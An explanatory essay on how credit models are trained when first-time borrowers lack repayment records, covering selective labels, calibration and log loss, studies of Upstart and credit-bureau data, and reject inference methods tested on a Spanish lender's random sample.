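# Specifying fairness objectives for AI credit models that serve first-time borrowers

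## How credit models learn, and why first-time borrowers are missing from the data

A credit model uses statistics to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these estimates to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. The model's builder also has to choose its objective, which consists of the quantity that training optimises and the rule that turns the model's scores into decisions. This choice is hardest for first-time borrowers, who have never had a formal loan and so have no repayment record. A lender finds out who repays only by lending, and it has lent to few or none of these people. Lenders, regulators and researchers have proposed quite different objectives in response, all of which have to deal with how lenders collect their data.

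### From applications to a cut-off

A lender records what it can about each loan applicant, such as income, employment, existing debts and, where one exists, a file from a credit bureau (a company that gathers borrowing records from many lenders). It approves some applicants and rejects the others. Over the following months, the approved borrowers repay or default. The lender then fits a model, often a logistic regression or a collection of decision trees, to these finished loans to find the combination of recorded facts that best separates repaid loans from defaults. The model estimates each new applicant's chance of repayment. Lenders commonly rescale this estimate into a score, approve everyone above a cut-off, and later use the new loans to train the next version.

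The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) lists what goes into FICO, the best-known American credit score. Payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. All of these describe past borrowing, so there is no data to calculate a score from when someone has never borrowed.

Where the cut-off belongs depends on the money at stake. Write p for the applicant's chance of repayment, g for what the lender gains on a repaid loan and l for what it loses on a default. The expected profit from lending is

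p × g − (1 − p) × l

while rejecting the applicant earns nothing. Lending is worthwhile as long as the expression is at least zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (g + l) ≥ l, so the lender should approve when

p ≥ l / (g + l).

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a simpler version of this break-even rule, in which the payoff is 1 − c for a repaid loan and −c for a default, so the cut-off is c. The break-even rule treats g and l as fixed, although a lender can raise g by charging more. It also leaves out what the lender learns by making the loan and what the borrower gains from it, both of which matter a good deal for first-time borrowers.

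### A lender with 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 have a credit file and 400 are first-time borrowers. It approves 450 of those with a credit file and 40 of the first-time borrowers.

| | With a credit file | First-time | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Approved, outcome known | 450 | 40 | 490 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 150 | 360 | 510 |
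| Share of applicants | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Share of known outcomes | 92% | 8% | 100% |

This lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 40 on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 40 / (10 + 40), or 80%. It therefore avoids a loss on a group of borrowers as long as no more than 20% of them default.

Six of the 40 first-time borrowers defaulted, a bad rate of 15%. The other 34 repaid, and the lender made 34 × 10 − 6 × 40 = 100 on the 40 loans. But the lender wants to know about all 400, and it has no evidence about whether the other 360 would have repaid. The default rate among the 400 could be anywhere from 1.5% (6/400), if all 360 would have repaid, to 91.5% (366/400), if all 360 would have defaulted.

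The gap between those two figures, 90 percentage points, equals the share of first-time applicants whom the lender rejected. For applicants with a file, the gap is 25 points, because the lender rejected only 150 of 600. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried such worst-case bounds in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and gave them up because they were so wide. The economist Charles Manski later made them a standard tool by treating their width as a measure of what the data can show without added assumptions.

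Chance adds a separate uncertainty. Six defaults in 40 loans are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an underlying default rate of about 7% to 29% among applicants like those 40. That interval includes 20%, the default rate at which lending stops being profitable. A lender ten times the size with the same approval rates would have a narrower interval, roughly 12% to 19%, but its worst-case range for all first-time applicants would still be 90 percentage points wide.

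The proportions in the example are realistic. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit, accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those borrowers default. New customers made 3,872 of the applications, about 40%. The bank accepted 6.5% of them, compared with 63.4% of existing customers, so new customers supplied only about 6% of the known outcomes. Some new customers had presumably borrowed from other banks, so they are a wider group than first-time borrowers, but they are missing from the data in much the same way. The paper also examines the 2014 records of Lending Club, a US online lender, which funded 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications and saw 41,161 of the funded loans default. The default rate across all those applications could be anywhere from 2.2%, if every unfunded loan would have been repaid,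 to 90.1%, if every one would have defaulted.

Testing the model does not reveal the problem, because the lender tests on the same kind of data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a bank that checks its predictions against known outcomes measures its error only among people it approved. Suppose the invented lender's model predicted that every first-time borrower would repay. It would be wrong about six of the 490 known outcomes, which would add 1.2 percentage points to its error rate. A modest improvement in its predictions for the 450 borrowers with files would more than offset that.

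### Why the outcomes are missing

Computer scientists call this problem selective labels, meaning that past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as an example, since a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) puts credit lending in the same class and treats both as missing-data problems. How much a lender can infer about rejected applicants then depends on why their outcomes are missing.

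Outcomes are missing at random when approval depended only on features available to the model. Approval need not be random in the everyday sense. Suppose the invented lender sorted its 400 first-time applicants into bands by recorded income and approved a tenth of each band by lottery. The approved people in each band are then representative of the rejected people in that band. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) shows that this assumption narrows the worst-case range to a single number. For the invented lender, that number is a default rate of 15%, or 60 defaults among the 400. The 360 rejected applicants would have included 54 defaulters, and lending to all 360 would have earned 306 × 10 − 54 × 40 = 900.

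Outcomes are missing not at random when approval also depended on something that the model cannot see and that is linked to repayment. Suppose instead that a loan officer interviewed the 400, learned things not recorded on the application form, such as whose employer was about to close, and then approved the 40 who seemed most secure. The 40 are safer than the 360, but their application forms look alike. If 30% of the 360 would have defaulted, lending to them would have lost the lender 1,800. The lender's records are identical in both examples, including the six defaults, but the lender should have approved everybody in the first example and was right to be cautious in the second. Records can also make first-time borrowers look worse than they are, for example when an officer approves acquaintances with little scrutiny and then finds it harder to collect money from them.

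It is very hard to tell from a real lender's data how much its loan officers knew about applicants beyond what was recorded. An earlier analysis of the German bank, which Bücker reproduced, compared people with the same recorded characteristics and estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for someone who would default. Bücker's 95% range, based on how well other values fitted the data, ran from about 1.6 to about 630,000, and he doesn't claim that even this range is reliably calibrated. The bank's officers may therefore have known almost nothing about who would repay beyond what was on the form, or almost everything.

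Even when outcomes are missing at random, a lender may have no approved borrowers similar to the applicants it rejected. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels even when no relevant fact is hidden. Strict approval rules show why. In 2014, Lending Club funded nobody with a credit score below 662, and 66% of the applications it declined fell below that line. In the extreme case, a lender never lends to people without a credit file. Its outcomes are technically missing at random because approval depends on one recorded fact, but it has no first-time borrowers to learn from.

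Missing repayment data is easy to overlook when a model agrees with past lending decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit score for small Malaysian firms that draws on their bank statements. It warns that training only on approved applicants can lead a lender to underestimate risk. It then scores the rejected applicants with the existing model, finds none in the low-risk band, and concludes that lenders could extend the score to applicants with little credit history. That conclusion seems too strong to me because no rejected firm had the chance to repay, a gap only a lender could fill. A model trained on the lender's past approvals could agree with its past rejections even if many of those rejections were mistakes.

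### No record, a thin file and a past rejection

Three things can keep a person out of the training data. Some people have no credit record, so the lender has neither the usual inputs to a score nor an outcome. Others have a thin file, a record too short or too old to give a reliable conventional score. FICO, for example, requires one account reported in the past six months and one that is at least six months old. Others were rejected for a loan in the past, so that loan has no outcome, though their file may be long and detailed. Many people face more than one of these barriers, which reinforce each other because most lenders want to see a score before they lend and a person needs a loan to get a score. The 360 rejected first-time applicants in the example have neither a repayment history nor an outcome.

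The standard estimate of how many US adults have no credit record was wrong for a decade. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, estimated that 25.9 million adults, or 11.0%, had no credit record in December 2010, a group that came to be called "credit invisible". In June 2025 the bureau corrected the 2010 figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8%. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, with Cooper Luce, 2025) attributes the error mainly to the original data set, which left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

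The newest estimate is that 7.0 million adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record but no score, 5.9% because the record was stale and 3.9% because it held too little information. The Federal Reserve estimates that roughly 32 million people in total, about one adult in eight, had no conventional score.

The correction also makes people with unscored records, rather than those with no record, the larger group in 2010, and by 2020 they outnumbered the others by more than three to one. So most Americans without a score do have a record at a credit bureau, though a record such as a single debt in collection is little help in predicting how a person would handle a new loan. Neither group matches first-time borrowers exactly. Someone with a stale record has usually borrowed before, while someone whose record contains only unpaid bills may never have had a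 loan.

The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24% of adults in low- and middle-income economies had borrowed formally in the year before the survey, up from 15% in 2014. Formal borrowing here means borrowing from a bank or similar institution, on a credit card or through a mobile money account. The report draws on surveys of about 148,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024, but most high-income economies were not asked about borrowing, so there is no world average. The share of adults who had borrowed formally ranged from 34% in East Asia and the Pacific to 12% in both Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East and North Africa. It was 22% among women and 26% among men, and 10 percentage points lower among adults in the poorest 40% of households than among the rest.

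These figures cover a single year, so the share of adults who have never had a formal loan is at most the remaining 76%. The 59% who borrowed from any source may be more informative, because it implies that about 35% of adults borrowed only from relatives, friends, savings clubs, shops and other informal lenders. Many of these people have repaid debts for years, but no formal lender has a record of it.

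### What an objective has to settle

A lender that trains a model on its past loans makes five choices, even if it doesn't consider them. Two of these are which outcome to predict and which population to represent. The usual outcome is default, often defined as falling ninety days behind on payments, but the lender could instead predict how much money it will lose or whether the borrower will be better off a year later. Training on the 490 known outcomes gives first-time borrowers 8% of the weight, though they make up 40% of the people the model will score. A broader population would also include people who never apply because they expect to be refused.

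The lender doesn't know whether the 510 rejected applicants would have repaid. It can ignore them, estimate their outcomes (which the industry calls reject inference), or approve some applicants it would normally turn down and see whether they repay.

A fourth choice is which differences between groups to measure, if any, and the missing data limit the options. A lender can easily compare approval rates because it knows whom it approved. Comparing approval rates among people who would repay is much harder. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender who calculates this gap between groups from approved applicants alone will always find it to be zero, because everyone in the sample got a loan.

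The decision rule comes last. The hypothetical lender could keep its cut-off at 80% for everyone, lower it for first-time applicants, or approve some people below it by lottery. Because 80% is the break-even point, the lender loses money on average when it approves applicants below it. Approving an applicant with a 75% chance of repayment costs it 2.50 on average (0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 10), so a lender that does this must believe that the information it gains, or the benefit to the borrower, is worth at least that much.

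## The case for predicting repayment as accurately as possible

The simplest objective is to estimate each applicant's chance of repayment as accurately as possible and apply the same break-even cut-off to everybody. On this view, a lender should pursue no other goal. If people who would repay can't get a loan, the lender has predicted badly and needs better data and models.

Many lenders think credit models should predict repayment as accurately as possible. Max Levchin, the founder of Affirm, a US company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, told investors in May that the computer scientists who started the company thought they could beat FICO with "more data, better techniques" (Affirm, 2026). Economists have made a similar case. A literature survey, *FinTech credit a critical review of the empirical literature* (2020), concludes that new data and methods help most in screening borrowers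 who are hard to assess, such as those with little credit history. Albanesi and Vamossy argue in *Credit Scores* (2024) that more accurate scoring would reduce lenders' losses and make access to credit more equitable.

### Equal risks and one cut-off

A model is calibrated when its predictions match actual repayment rates, so that about 85% of the applicants it scores at 85% repay. If this holds within every group, a score of 85% means the same for a first-time borrower as for someone with twenty years of loans, and a single cut-off treats them alike. If the invented lender instead lowered the cut-off to 75% for first-time borrowers only, it would approve a first-time borrower at 76% and reject a safer applicant with a credit file at 79%.

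But a lender using a perfectly calibrated model can still reject every applicant who would repay. In the version of the example where 30% of the 360 rejected first-time applicants would have defaulted, 286 of all 400 first-time applicants (71.5%) would have repaid. A model that scored all 400 at 71.5% would be perfectly calibrated, but with the cut-off at 80% the lender would reject them all.

Now suppose that bank-account data sort the 400 into two halves, with repayment rates of 90% and 53%. The average is still 71.5%, but the 200 people in the first half now clear the cut-off, and lending to them earns 180 × 10 − 20 × 40 = 1,000. The strongest argument for accuracy is that it lets the lender make money and lend to 180 people who would repay, without lowering the cut-off for anyone. The lender still rejects 106 people in the other half who would have repaid, but a defender of this view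 would say it should look for better data.

### What the training objective rewards

Lenders often train these models by minimising log loss. Let y be 1 if a borrower repaid and 0 if not, and let p be the predicted chance of repayment. Over the n approved loans with known outcomes, the log loss is

L = −(1/n) × Σ [ y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ].

A prediction of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum if the borrower repays and 2.30 if the borrower defaults, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a share r of some indistinguishable borrowers repays and the model predicts p for each of them, the average loss is −[r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives r/p = (1 − r)/(1 − p), and so p = r. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the true repayment rate, without adjusting it up or down for any group.

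But the sum covers approved loans only. For the invented lender it splits into

L = (450/490) × L(file) + (40/490) × L(first-time),

where the last terms are the average losses on each kind of borrower.

Suppose 45 of the 450 borrowers with files defaulted (10%), as did 6 of the 40 first-time borrowers (15%). A model that predicts the right rate for each group has a log loss of 0.3331. A model that ignores the difference and predicts the pooled repayment rate of 89.6% for everyone has a log loss of 0.3340, only 0.3% worse. Builders usually penalise complexity, or stop the model from splitting off very small sets of loans, so that it doesn't mistake chance for a pattern. Because treating the groups separately improves log loss so little, these safeguards can keep the model from learning anything specific to first-time borrowers, and its predictions for them move towards the average for everyone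 else.

For first-time borrowers, the model has to rely on facts such as income and employment, and its training data on how those facts relate to repayment comes mostly from people with credit files. Its predictions for first-time borrowers therefore bunch together, and most of the group can fall on the same side of the cut-off.

This is often the wrong side. Albanesi and Vamossy found that short credit histories and recent applications for credit lower conventional scores, and that young, low-income and minority borrowers often have both. The model can also make the opposite error if it treats the rejected first-time applicants as if they were as safe as the 40 the lender approved.

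Log loss is also a poor guide to which data a lender should buy. The bank-account data in the example were worth 1,000, but most of that value came from people the lender had previously rejected, whose outcomes don't count in L. A lender that wants better predictions for everyone can therefore still spend its money on predicting repayment by the people it already serves.

### Upstart's "invisible primes"

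The most detailed evidence that better prediction widens access comes from Upstart, a US online platform for unsecured personal loans. Upstart uses alternative data, meaning information not found in credit records, such as education and job history. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) studied Upstart's loans from 2014 to early 2021 and compared its decisions with those of a traditional model, a logistic regression without alternative data. Upstart had developed that model in coordination with the CFPB for regulatory reporting.

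In a December 2022 draft, Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that the traditional model would have rejected 70% of the borrowers with credit scores below 640 whom Upstart funded. Their February 2022 draft put the figure at 60%. Both abstracts describe these figures as increases in the chance of rejection, but the text gives them as the chance itself. Above 740, the traditional model and Upstart's approved people at similar rates. The traditional model would also have charged low-scoring borrowers higher interest, and Upstart's loans to them were no less profitable than its other loans. The people who gained most had low scores and short credit histories but rarely defaulted, hence the name "invisible primes".

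The researchers then added the alternative data to the traditional model to separate the effect of the data from the effect of Upstart's more complex method. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. About two thirds of the improvement in AUC came from the extra data and one third from the method.

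Upstart supplied the data, and Carmichael worked there, although the agreement with the company protected the researchers' independence. A larger problem is that repayment of Upstart loans is known only for applicants Upstart funded. For rejected applicants, the researchers had up to twelve months of later credit reports, which show how these people handled other debts. The rejection figures don't depend on repayment, since they compare two models' decisions on the same people. But the traditional model would have approved some applicants whom Upstart rejected, and nobody knows how well they would have repaid an Upstart loan.

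Selection may also explain the study's finding that, among Upstart's funded borrowers, people with a credit score of 620 defaulted about as often as people with 660. Upstart presumably funded applicants at 620 only when other facts about them looked good, which would flatten the relationship between score and default even if the score was informative among all applicants. Among applicants Upstart had disqualified, a higher score went with fewer credit card defaults. But the researchers say that Upstart's model outperformed the score among rejected applicants too, so selection is unlikely to be the full explanation.

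The study is also less informative about first-time borrowers than its title suggests. The researchers had more than 900,000 loans and kept the 770,523 that came with a conventional credit score, so the sample excludes anyone without one. The average borrower had 18 accounts on file, and most loans refinanced credit card debt. The invisible primes were people whose credit records made them look riskier than they were, and few if any were borrowing for the first time.

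### Better use of the same records

Albanesi and Vamossy tested how much a better method could improve default predictions without new data. They used Experian credit records for a representative panel of one million US households from 2004 to 2015, and defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any debt within the next two years. They trained a combination of a neural network and decision trees on 79 facts from credit reports and compared it with a widely used credit score. To keep the test fair, they trained the model on one quarter's data and used it to predict defaults starting two years later.

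Their model had an average AUC of about 0.91, against 0.85 for the credit score. They concluded that the score put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category. It misclassified 26% of people with the best scores ("superprime"), 47% of subprime borrowers and 70% of near prime borrowers, the category just above subprime. Of the people the score labelled subprime, 22% defaulted at rates typical of near prime borrowers, and 15% at rates typical of the deep subprime category below. The difference matters to a lender because the default rate was 22% in the near prime category and 68% in the deep subprime one.

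Nobody can observe one person's chance of default, so the 41% depends on using Albanesi and Vamossy's own model to measure risk. That seems reasonable, since the default rates it predicted were within five percentage points of the actual rates in every risk category. The model also ranked young, low-income and, in most cases, minority borrowers more favourably than the credit score did, especially those who went on to repay. The researchers attribute this to the model's better handling of poor data, including thin files, and to its lower weight on length of credit history, which explains 8% of the variation in its rankings, compared with 15% for the credit score.

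This supports the view that poor prediction excludes good borrowers, at least for people with something on their credit record, since the model can't score anyone else. Its outcomes are also selective, because the definition counts people with no debts as not defaulting, even though they had nothing to default on.

### Affirm's 2026 model

Current practice is moving in the direction Albanesi and Vamossy recommend. At the May investor event, Affirm's president, Libor Michalek, said the company would move all its models to transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. He said a transformer Affirm had released as an experiment was already performing much better than a conventional model it released a month later. Affirm judges its models by how many people it can approve at a given delinquency rate.

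By September the new model was in use at US checkouts. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026), it learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history and approves some people whom earlier models would have declined, including people with no FICO score. A second article, *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026), gives the example of two people with the same number of missed payments. One had a bad year and has paid on time since, and the other has just begun to miss payments. A model that uses the order of events can tell them apart. Chime, a US financial technology company, has made a similar change. In *From Tabular to Transformers*, its engineers report that four models, including one that predicts loan default, made relative gains of 13% to 35% on a measure of how well a model picks out rare events.

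These accounts come from the companies themselves, and Affirm gave its own to investors and the trade press. Affirm also has advantages that most lenders lack. It decides on each purchase separately and makes short loans, so it learns quickly from its mistakes and usually loses little on each one. A bank offering a five-year loan would have to wait much longer to learn from its mistakes.

It is also unclear how much the new model helps first-time borrowers. A person without a FICO score may already have a loan, for example because they opened their first account four months ago. If someone has never borrowed, their credit history contains few events or none, so a model that uses the order of those events has little data to work with. A lender then needs other data, such as delivery-app orders, which *Building Credit at Your Doorstep* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using to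 predict creditworthiness.

### Who gains from a better model

Critics of accuracy-only training point out that a more accurate model can also lead a lender to reject people it would have approved. Suppose 100 applicants all score 82%, and the invented lender approves every one of them. Better data then show that 60 of them have a 90% chance of repaying and 40 have a 70% chance. The average is still 82%, but the lender now rejects the 40. Better prediction tends to add approvals in groups whose average was below the cut-off and remove them in groups whose average was just above it. Approvals hardly change in groups about which the new data contain little information.

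Di Maggio and colleagues found that the people who lost out, those whom only the traditional model would have accepted, tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have been to college. An applicant's education may well help predict repayment, but using it moves credit towards graduates.

The best-known evidence on race comes from US mortgages. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared machine learning with simpler statistical methods for predicting default. According to Di Maggio and colleagues' summary, machine learning lowered the estimated default risk of white, non-Hispanic borrowers but not that of other ethnic groups. A lender could therefore improve accuracy and widen the gap between groups, even if it applied one cut-off to everybody and did not use race.

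Albanesi and Vamossy respond directly to this concern, since their model improved the standing of most of the groups that critics worry about. I think the two findings are compatible, because the researchers compared their models with different baselines. Albanesi and Vamossy used a commercial score that puts a lot of weight on length of credit history, so almost any model that gave it less weight would help people with short histories. The mortgage researchers started from simpler statistical models, which may not have weighted it so heavily. Albanesi and Vamossy's evidence on race is indirect. Their records give a person's zip code but not race, so their results for minority borrowers presumably depend on where people live.

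A defender of accuracy can still say that the 40 people who lost their loans were bad risks all along, and had looked safer only because their neighbours repaid well. That answer is fair if the new predictions are right, but it is much weaker for first-time borrowers, because a lender has few outcomes to check those predictions against.

### Borrowers whom new screening leaves out

A lender's decisions also change which applicants go to other lenders. *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) models a market in which lenders compete and can pay for better screening. An earlier draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (2025), sets out the mechanism.

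In the model, good borrowers repay and bad borrowers default. Borrowers also differ in opacity, which is how hard it is to tell which kind they are. First-time borrowers would mostly count as opaque. The market settles into three parts. Lenders with little screening ability offer a low rate to people who are easy to assess. Lenders with better technology serve harder cases, at rates that rise with opacity. The remaining lenders don't screen at all and charge everyone a very high rate to cover their losses.

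One lender's screening can raise what another lender's customers pay. Suppose a lender that doesn't screen has 100 customers, of whom 80 repay, and loses 40 on each default. It needs to earn 20 × 40 / 80 = 10 on each repaid loan to break even. If a competitor with a better model attracts 30 of the customers who would repay, only 50 are left to cover the same 20 defaults. The lender then needs to earn 20 × 40 / 50 = 16 on each of their loans, even though they are as reliable as before.

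Farboodi and colleagues nevertheless found that AI can help the people it leaves out. They represented AI as new lenders that can more cheaply screen the borrowers whose credit risk is hardest to judge. The new lenders take some business from lenders that don't screen. Those lenders have already raised their capital, so they have to cut their rates to lend it all out. I would not count on this short-run benefit lasting, because lenders can eventually withdraw their capital.

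Farboodi and colleagues modeled open banking, in which institutions share customers' data, as new lenders that can more cheaply screen people who are already fairly easy to assess. The borrowers who were hardest to assess gained when this screening covered only the easiest cases, but were worse off when it covered a wider range of people that still excluded them. More data in the market can therefore hurt first-time borrowers if the data are mostly about other people.

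The October 2026 version adds a point about lenders whose models make similar errors. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* that such lenders can divide the market more sharply and make some borrowers pay more, even when no single lender's accuracy has changed. These results are theoretical and do not include measurements of actual lenders. But lenders that train on similar credit files could easily make the same errors about people who have no file, so a first-time borrower whom one lender misjudges could expect the same answer from the rest.

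## The case for estimating the missing repayment outcomes

Many credit-scoring statisticians trace the problem to lenders training and testing a model on the people they approved, then using it on everyone who applies. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, argue that this harms both training and testing, so both should include rejected applicants.

On this view, the lender should still minimise log loss, but over all 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, not only the 490 with known outcomes. This requires estimating the loss terms for the other 510. Reject inference methods differ mainly in where those estimates come from.

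### Labelling the rejected applicants

The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) describes this as an option for lenders that approve nearly everyone, but does not recommend it. The method would work very badly for the invented lender. The first-time group would appear to default at a rate of 91.5%, because the lender rejected 360 of its 400 members.

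In hard cut-off labelling, the analyst fits a model to the lender's approved loans, scores the rejected applicants with it, labels those above some chance of default as defaulters and the rest as repayers, and then refits the model on everybody. Suppose the first model gives all 360 rejected first-time applicants a 15% chance of default. With a threshold of 50%, the analyst labels every one of them as a repayer, and the default rate among all 400 first-time applicants falls to 1.5%. With a threshold of 10%, the analyst labels every one as a defaulter, and the rate rises to 91.5%. So even if the model's average is correct, the labels can give a badly wrong default rate. The method needs a model that holds for rejected applicants and also separates defaulters from repayers almost perfectly.

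Parcelling avoids this by working with rates. The analyst sorts applicants into bands by predicted risk and measures the default rate among the approved borrowers in each band. They then multiply that rate by a factor they choose, to allow for rejected applicants being riskier, and randomly label that share of the band's rejected applicants as defaulters.

Suppose the 400 first-time applicants fall into three bands and the lender approved a tenth of each.

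| Band | Approved | Defaulted | Default rate | Rejected | Labelled defaulters, factor 1 | Labelled defaulters, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 20 | 1 | 5% | 180 | 9 | 18 |
| Middle | 10 | 2 | 20% | 90 | 18 | 36 |
| Riskiest | 10 | 3 | 30% | 90 | 27 | 54 |
| All | 40 | 6 | 15% | 360 | 54 | 108 |

With a factor of 1, parcelling estimates that 54 of the 360 would default, and lending to all 360 would earn 900. With a factor of 2, it estimates 108 defaults, and lending to all 360 would lose 1,800. These are the two results from the opening example, where the lender had approved people either by lottery or on the advice of an officer who picked the safest. The result depends on which of these the analyst assumes, and the lender's records can't show which is true.

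The bands are still useful. Lending to the 180 rejected people in the safest band earns 1,350 with a factor of 1 and 900 with a factor of 2, and it loses money only if the factor is above 4. The lender could therefore approve them without resolving the disagreement about the factor. However, the 5% default rate is uncertain because it comes from one default in 20 loans, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 24%.

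Parcelling also gives first-time borrowers more weight. They supplied 8% of the known outcomes, but they make up 40% of the training data once the analyst has labelled all 510 rejected applicants. That is enough for the model to treat them separately, although the number of real defaults among them is still six.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) adapts self-learning to credit. The analyst trains a model on the approved loans, scores the rejected applicants, and adds only those with very high or very low scores to the training data, labeled with the predicted outcome. They retrain and repeat until no confident predictions remain. This assumes that the model's confident predictions are correct, even for people unlike those it was trained on. If some are wrong, the next model is trained on the wrong labels.

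### Weighting the approved loans

Reweighting invents no labels. It makes each approved borrower stand in for the similar people whom the lender rejected. The weight for an approved borrower with recorded characteristics x is

w(x) = share of all applicants with x / share of approved applicants with x,

which by Bayes' rule equals the overall approval rate divided by the approval rate for people with x. The analyst multiplies each borrower's log loss by this weight before adding up.

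The invented lender approved 49% of all applicants, 75% of those with a credit file and 10% of first-time applicants. The weights are therefore 0.49 / 0.75 = 0.65 for a borrower with a file and 0.49 / 0.10 = 4.9 for a first-time borrower. The 40 first-time borrowers now have a total weight of 196 out of 490, or 40%, which is their share of applicants.

The method works only if outcomes are missing at random and the lender has approved at least a few people of every kind. If a group's approval rate is zero, it has no borrowers to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives examples of how the missing-at-random condition fails, such as approvals that drew on interviews, free text or documents nobody logged.

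Large weights also make the sample less informative. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the invented lender it is 490² / 1,152, or about 208, so the 490 weighted loans are about as informative as 208 equally weighted ones. The loss was much larger at the German bank discussed earlier, where Bücker calculates that weighting leaves the 4,000 accepted loans with an effective sample size of 342.

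### Modelling the lender's decision

The economist James Heckman proposed a method in the 1970s for outcomes that are missing not at random. It uses two equations, one for the lender's decision and one for the result:

approve if a(x) + u > 0,

default if b(x) + v > 0.

Here u stands for the unrecorded factors that moved the lender towards approval, and v for the unrecorded factors that push a borrower towards default. Heckman's method estimates the correlation between u and v, which is negative if loan officers judge unrecorded risk well.

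The analyst first fits the approval equation to all applicants, then uses it to calculate how favourable the unrecorded facts must have been, on average, for an applicant with given characteristics to get a loan. With u normally distributed, this average is φ(a) / Φ(a), where φ is the height of the normal curve at a and Φ is the area to its left. The average is 0.42 standard deviations for a group with a 75% approval rate and 1.75 for a group with a 10% rate, such as the first-time applicants. The lender's 40 first-time borrowers therefore had to be unusual in some way the file doesn't show, and Heckman's method corrects much more strongly for them. The analyst adds this quantity as an extra column when predicting default, and its coefficient shows how strongly the officers' unrecorded knowledge was related to repayment.

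The estimate depends on an assumed joint distribution for the unobserved factors that affect approval and repayment. It is also fragile unless some recorded fact affects approval but not repayment, such as which of several officers happened to take the application. Without such a fact, the analyst can separate the effect of the officers' knowledge from the ordinary effect of x only by the curvature of φ/Φ.

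### The random sample at Monedo

To see which of these methods works, a researcher needs to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Data from Monedo, an online lender, come close to providing this information. Kozodoi and colleagues, several of whom had worked at Monedo, used its records of small loans in Spain from 2013 to 2019. The records cover 39,579 applications that Monedo scored and accepted, 18,047 that it scored and rejected, and 1,967 loans that it granted without scoring the applicants. The researchers used the unscored loans to represent everyone who applied.

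Among the accepted loans, 39% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three consecutive months behind, compared with 66% in the random sample. If Monedo approved 30% of applicants, the middle of the range that Kozodoi and colleagues give for its history, the bad rate b among those it rejected satisfies 0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × b = 66%. That makes b about 78%, so roughly one rejected applicant in five would have repaid. The counts above suggest an approval rate of 69%, which would put b over 100%, so the data set presumably leaves out many rejections.

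Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model with each method and tested it on the random sample. They measured AUC and the bad rate among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Method | AUC | Bad rate among the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
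| Hard cut-off labelling | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman, equations fitted together | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman, in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Ordinary self-learning | 0.806 | 23.9% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad hurt performance the most, even though the label was probably right for about four in five of them. A model trained that way learns to predict Monedo's old decisions. The standard methods raised AUC by about half a point at best and hardly changed the bad rate, and some made it worse. Parcelling worked best with a factor of 1, which treats rejected applicants as no riskier than accepted ones with the same score.

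Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, did better because it labels applicants more selectively. It first discards the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, and in some settings the most similar ones too. A simple logistic regression then labels a few of the rest, marking more as defaulters than as repayers, and a more powerful model trained on the enlarged data does the final scoring. In their simulations, the best models used labels for only about 3% to 9% of rejected applicants. Adding more labeled applicants made the training data more representative but the predictions worse, because many of the extra labels were wrong.

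In simulations, Heckman's approach did better than bias-aware self-learning only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions using information the model didn't have, and it did very badly when approval was fully automatic. Monedo's approvals were automatic, so the table provides little evidence about banks where officers use their judgement.

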